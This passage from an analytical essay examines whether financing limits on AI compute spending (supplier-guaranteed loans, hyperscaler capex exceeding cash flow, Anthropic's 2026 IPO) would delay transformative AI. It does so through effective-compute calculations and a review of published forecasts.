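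Epoch therefore concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding limit on frontier compute in the near term. Anthropic's borrowing is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow several times its annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about sevenfold, which makes the early lenders look prudent and should make the next loan easier.

It is weaker evidence about what happens at ten or twenty times the size, because suppliers carry so much of the risk. Suppose Anthropic repaid the chip loans evenly over five years and defaulted after two. The senior lenders would still be owed $18 billion. If the racks lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues used for chips, they would be worth about 52% of their price, or $18 billion, and Broadcom would owe next to nothing. But Anthropic would most likely default in a slump, when other owners were selling chips too. If the racks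 sold for half as much, Broadcom would owe $9 billion while its own sales were collapsing.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for OpenAI and other developers as well as Anthropic. On the same terms, the guarantees could approach $580 billion. No supplier has shown that it could honour guarantees of that size, and lenders would presumably take that into account. Epoch expects a record of payments to make later deals cheaper. That could happen, but the loans in its study predate the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026, and most of the payments have yet to be made.

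### Whether investors are still willing

Until recently, the biggest cloud companies, or *hyperscalers*, could pay for data centres from their own earnings. Epoch AI compared capital expenditure (capex) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Between the release of GPT-4 and early 2026, capex grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

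It did so about on time. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capex that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By a narrower measure that counts only cash payments, capex rose 108% while operating cash flow rose 10.4%, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). The four companies' combined *free cash flow*, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was about minus $25 billion.

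The shortfall varied by company. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, but positive $18.6 billion at Microsoft. Epoch's trends implied that free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta later that year, so both got there sooner than projected. Not all of the shortfall was due to AI. Alphabet also paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and built up stocks of TPUs to sell. Microsoft spent less than planned because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

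These companies are profitable and can borrow, so negative free cash flow doesn't mean they are in trouble. Meta alone had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Google's cloud revenue also doubled in a year, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. But each further rise in capex will depend more on outside financing. FactSet (2026) describes the hyperscalers turning to bonds, new shares and large leases to keep building.

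Shareholders have begun to object to AI spending. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, and Alphabet's fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

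Two weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. On 17 November its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the final sale was 980 million shares at $83, which raised about $81 billion. Investors put up a third more during a sell-off than the company had asked for two days earlier. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but recovered, and by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

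Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With the proceeds of the offering, it could cover about three times the payments due under its agreements by September 2027. It could also, in principle, buy the $200 billion cluster that Epoch AI projected for the largest training runs of 2030.

OpenAI has had a harder year. As early as April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after the company spent so heavily on compute, while Anthropic had won credit for restraint. If investors leave one developer for another, the first may have to slow down, but the frontier keeps advancing as long as the second can spend. In an industry-wide shortage of capital, even the strongest developers would fail to raise money, and hyperscalers would cut their plans for lack of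 funds. Neither had happened by early December. The four hyperscalers' guidance for 2026 stood at $720 billion to $740 billion, with the top end $5 billion lower than in July because of Microsoft's late deliveries.

One company's trouble could still spread, because the companies are one another's customers. In 2025 OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and paid nearly half of that to Microsoft, more than OpenAI earned from all its own customers. Part of the cloud revenue that reassures Microsoft's shareholders therefore came from OpenAI's investors. If they stopped investing, Microsoft would lose revenue and have less reason to build. The Bank of England warned about links of this sort in its Financial Stability Report in late November. According to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026), the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular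 and opaque" and said stress in one area was more likely to spread to others. It also said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

That sum would have to grow very fast to sustain the present rate of building. Suppose hyperscalers' capex and operating cash flow both start at $800 billion a year, roughly where they met in the third quarter of 2026, and follow Epoch's trends. By the autumn of 2028 capex would be $2.3 trillion a year and cash flow $1.2 trillion, so outside investors would have to supply $1.1 trillion a year, rising to $2.4 trillion by the autumn of 2029. AI revenue could close part of the gap by raising cash flow, but in the latest quarter cash flow grew at less than half its earlier rate. S&P Global Ratings, cited by 王, expects free cash flow at six of the largest companies to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by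 2029. For that recovery to happen, either AI has to start generating returns much faster than it does now, or capex growth has to fall well below 70% a year before the end of the decade.

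## What a spending limit would do to the arrival of transformative AI

Forecasters can turn a spending path into an arrival date by tracking *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in *algorithmic efficiency* since a base year. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If a better method halves the compute a model needs to reach some score, effective compute doubles, though the chips do no more arithmetic. If runs stay the same length, then each year

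> growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Transformative AI arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. Nobody knows that level, so Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* calculates a probability for each year instead of a single date.

A spending ceiling sets the first factor to about 1. The length of any delay then depends on the other two factors, and on whether they would keep growing without new money.

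### What the models assumed about spending

The best-known model of this kind is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough to train a general intelligence. Epoch AI explains that the report offers six hypotheses about how much, ranging from the computation in one person's early life to the computation in all of evolution.

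Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. Growth would then slow towards a cap of 1% of US GDP. The starting point was too high, since Grok 4 cost about half as much, but the growth rate was far too low. Doubling every two years is growth of 1.4x a year, while Epoch AI has measured 2.4x to 3.5x. Even if spending grew only 2.4x a year from Grok 4's cost, it would overtake Cotra's path around the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found growth of about 3.1x a year between 2009 and mid-2022, so Cotra's path implied a sharp slowdown.

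One of the most influential forecasts of transformative AI, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, already included a spending cap. Its other assumptions were cautious too, with the price of computation halving every 2.5 years and the compute needed for a given result halving every two to three. Together with the spending path, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.3x to 2.6x a year. The report still gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra warned on releasing the report that the numbers were "very much in flux", and in 2022 moved the median to 2040.

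In later models, spending responds to what AI can do. In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, investment grows faster once AI can do enough valuable work for investors to notice, and keeps growing until it reaches a fixed share of world output. ChatGPT seems to have sped up investment in roughly this way. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, instead calculates how much an economy should invest in compute, given the output that automation would later bring. The result is far more than companies were spending at the time, but actual investors can't see those returns in advance.

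### Three more orders of magnitude

Suppose, purely for illustration, that transformative AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, or three more orders of magnitude. If it needed six more, all the times given below would double.

With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year and reaches the level assumed necessary for transformative AI, a 1,000-fold increase, in 2.6 years. If spending per run stops growing, better chips still increase the compute a fixed budget buys by 1.49x a year. Together with the algorithmic gains, this makes effective compute grow about 4.5x a year, so the same increase takes 4.6 years.

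Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which need chips. If a flat budget halved that progress on a log scale, the 3x yearly gain would fall to √3, or about 1.7x. Effective compute would then grow 2.6x a year, close to the rate on Cotra's path, in which spending keeps rising, and the same increase would take 7.3 years.

The 3x figure is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Some forecasters now use about 10x.

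| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Compute grows 5x | Spending flat | Spending flat, algorithmic progress halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 3x | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 7.3 years |
| 3.5x | 2.4 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 10x | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |

At 10x a year, a freeze on spending costs less than a year, provided that algorithms keep improving at the old pace.

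### How far algorithms depend on compute

Halving is a guess, and Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to think it too mild. They forecast the *time horizon*, a measure devised by the AI evaluator METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
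2. Algorithmic efficiency improves as developers spend compute on experiments, while new ideas get harder to find. In the long run its growth rate settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to experiments, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.
3. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow in step, both sources of progress are proportional to compute growth. Halving that growth rate therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

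On a log scale, growth of 1.49x a year is a quarter as fast as growth of 5x a year. If step 2 holds exactly, a flat budget would also slow algorithmic progress to a quarter of its old rate, and the three orders of magnitude would take about 10 years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

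The evidence for the power law is decent but comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in (log) time horizon, though the largest models fell somewhat below the line. The assumption that compute is the only bottleneck in research is more doubtful. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model's assumptions rule out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress becomes self-sustaining on a fixed stock of chips.

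Progress since then has also been faster than the model predicted. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR now finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Their growth rate has therefore roughly doubled, but there is no sign that the growth rate of the leading developers' compute has doubled too. Better training methods or AI's own contribution to research must account for much of the difference, so progress is not strictly proportional to compute.

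More money can also make large training runs possible sooner. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* considers a US government programme that spends $244 billion a year for three years, which it equates to NASA's share of GDP at the peak of Apollo. This would pay for a training run of about 1.2e29 FLOP, around two years ahead of schedule. That is a modest gain for over $700 billion, but it would matter if private investors had just stopped increasing their spending.

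### Whether better AI can pay for its own scaling

The usual reply to the objection is that the spending limit rises as AI improves. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. This loop, which You and Bye describe in their account of developers' revenue, has been working, since revenue has grown at least as fast as spending on compute.

The loop can weaken considerably and still produce faster growth than a flat budget. If developers spend a constant share of revenue on compute, the annual growth factor for their compute is 1.49 times the factor for their revenue. With algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year, the three orders of magnitude take 2.7 years if revenue triples annually, 3.2 years if it doubles, and 3.9 years if it grows only 30%.

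The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss how OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid everyone for compute because they earn more from each unit of it (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, 2026). Outbidding others can expand the two companies' compute only until they hold most of the world's chips.

The timing condition is harder to meet. A cluster takes two years to build, so investors have to commit in 2028 to one that starts work in 2030, based on what AI earns in 2028. If they lose patience that year, and the 2030 cluster would have produced AI capable of most office work, that AI's earnings come too late to help pay for the cluster. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually produce the same AI, at which point revenue would jump and spending could take off again. Late returns therefore interrupt the loop, possibly for a long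 time, but don't end it permanently.

Large returns may come early in AI research, since AI that improves algorithms raises effective compute even if no customer has paid for it. In METR's new measurements, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They did much worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. This is a serious gap because choosing what to test is a large part of research.

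METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI research is speeding up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. It observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

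If that doubling applied to effective compute, growth would rise from 15x a year to 225x. With compute still growing 5x, algorithmic efficiency would account for the other 45x. At that pace, a developer could stop increasing its spending, lose half its algorithmic progress on a log scale, and still cover the three orders of magnitude in about three years, only slightly longer than the 2.6 years on the original trend. Applying the doubling to effective compute is generous, since a gain on benchmarks may not correspond to an equal gain in effective compute.

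AI research labour also costs money. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers each went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million per researcher. A company with a fixed budget would have to take that compute from training, experiments or customers.

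Benchmarks may also make the returns look nearer than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If horizons double every 3.6 months, real work would be about a year and a half behind the extrapolations, and Naam finds the gap widening. The doubling time looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

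### The ceilings beside the forecasts

Whether the ceiling matters depends on how soon one expects transformative AI. Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated AI research would compress years of progress into one. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives around a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He mainly doubts the software-only singularity, giving it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports even later dates from a panel polled in the spring.

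| Years | Spending limits on present trends | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2030 | OpenAI and Anthropic use about 80% of the world's AI compute; a single developer's compute bill passes $1.2 trillion a year | AI matches the best experts in every field (Dwarkesh Patel) |
| 2030 to 2035 | The hardware for the largest run costs $1.2 trillion, followed by the amortised cost of the run itself | |
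| 2040 | | Full automation (Erdil's median) |
| 2047 to 2050 | | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (medians of superforecasters and experts, assuming it happens this century) |

On the shortest timeline, transformative AI arrives before spending reaches most of the ceilings, though limits on chips and company budgets could start to constrain scaling a year or two before it arrives. On the longer timelines, it arrives 5 to 20 years after spending growth slows.

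Averaging these dates would be misleading because they refer to different milestones. Matching the best experts is harder than beating nine professionals in ten, and "full automation" may include physical work. None of the milestones is the same as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which could come some years after the technology exists. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. That 69-year gap is far longer than any delay calculated above.

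Adding the delay from a spending limit to a forecast of 2047 would probably count slower scaling twice, because someone who gives that date has probably already allowed for it, as Cotra did explicitly. A ceiling changes how the probability of transformative AI is spread over time. If each further order of magnitude of effective compute is equally likely to be the one that produces it, the chance per year falls once spending goes flat, to 55% of its former level if algorithms keep their pace and 35% if their progress halves. The years before the ceiling then carry an unusually large share of the probability, and a long tail follows. In the slower case, effective compute would still grow by six orders of magnitude between 2032 and 2047 if chips kept improving at today's rate, though the same growth takes about five years at the present pace.
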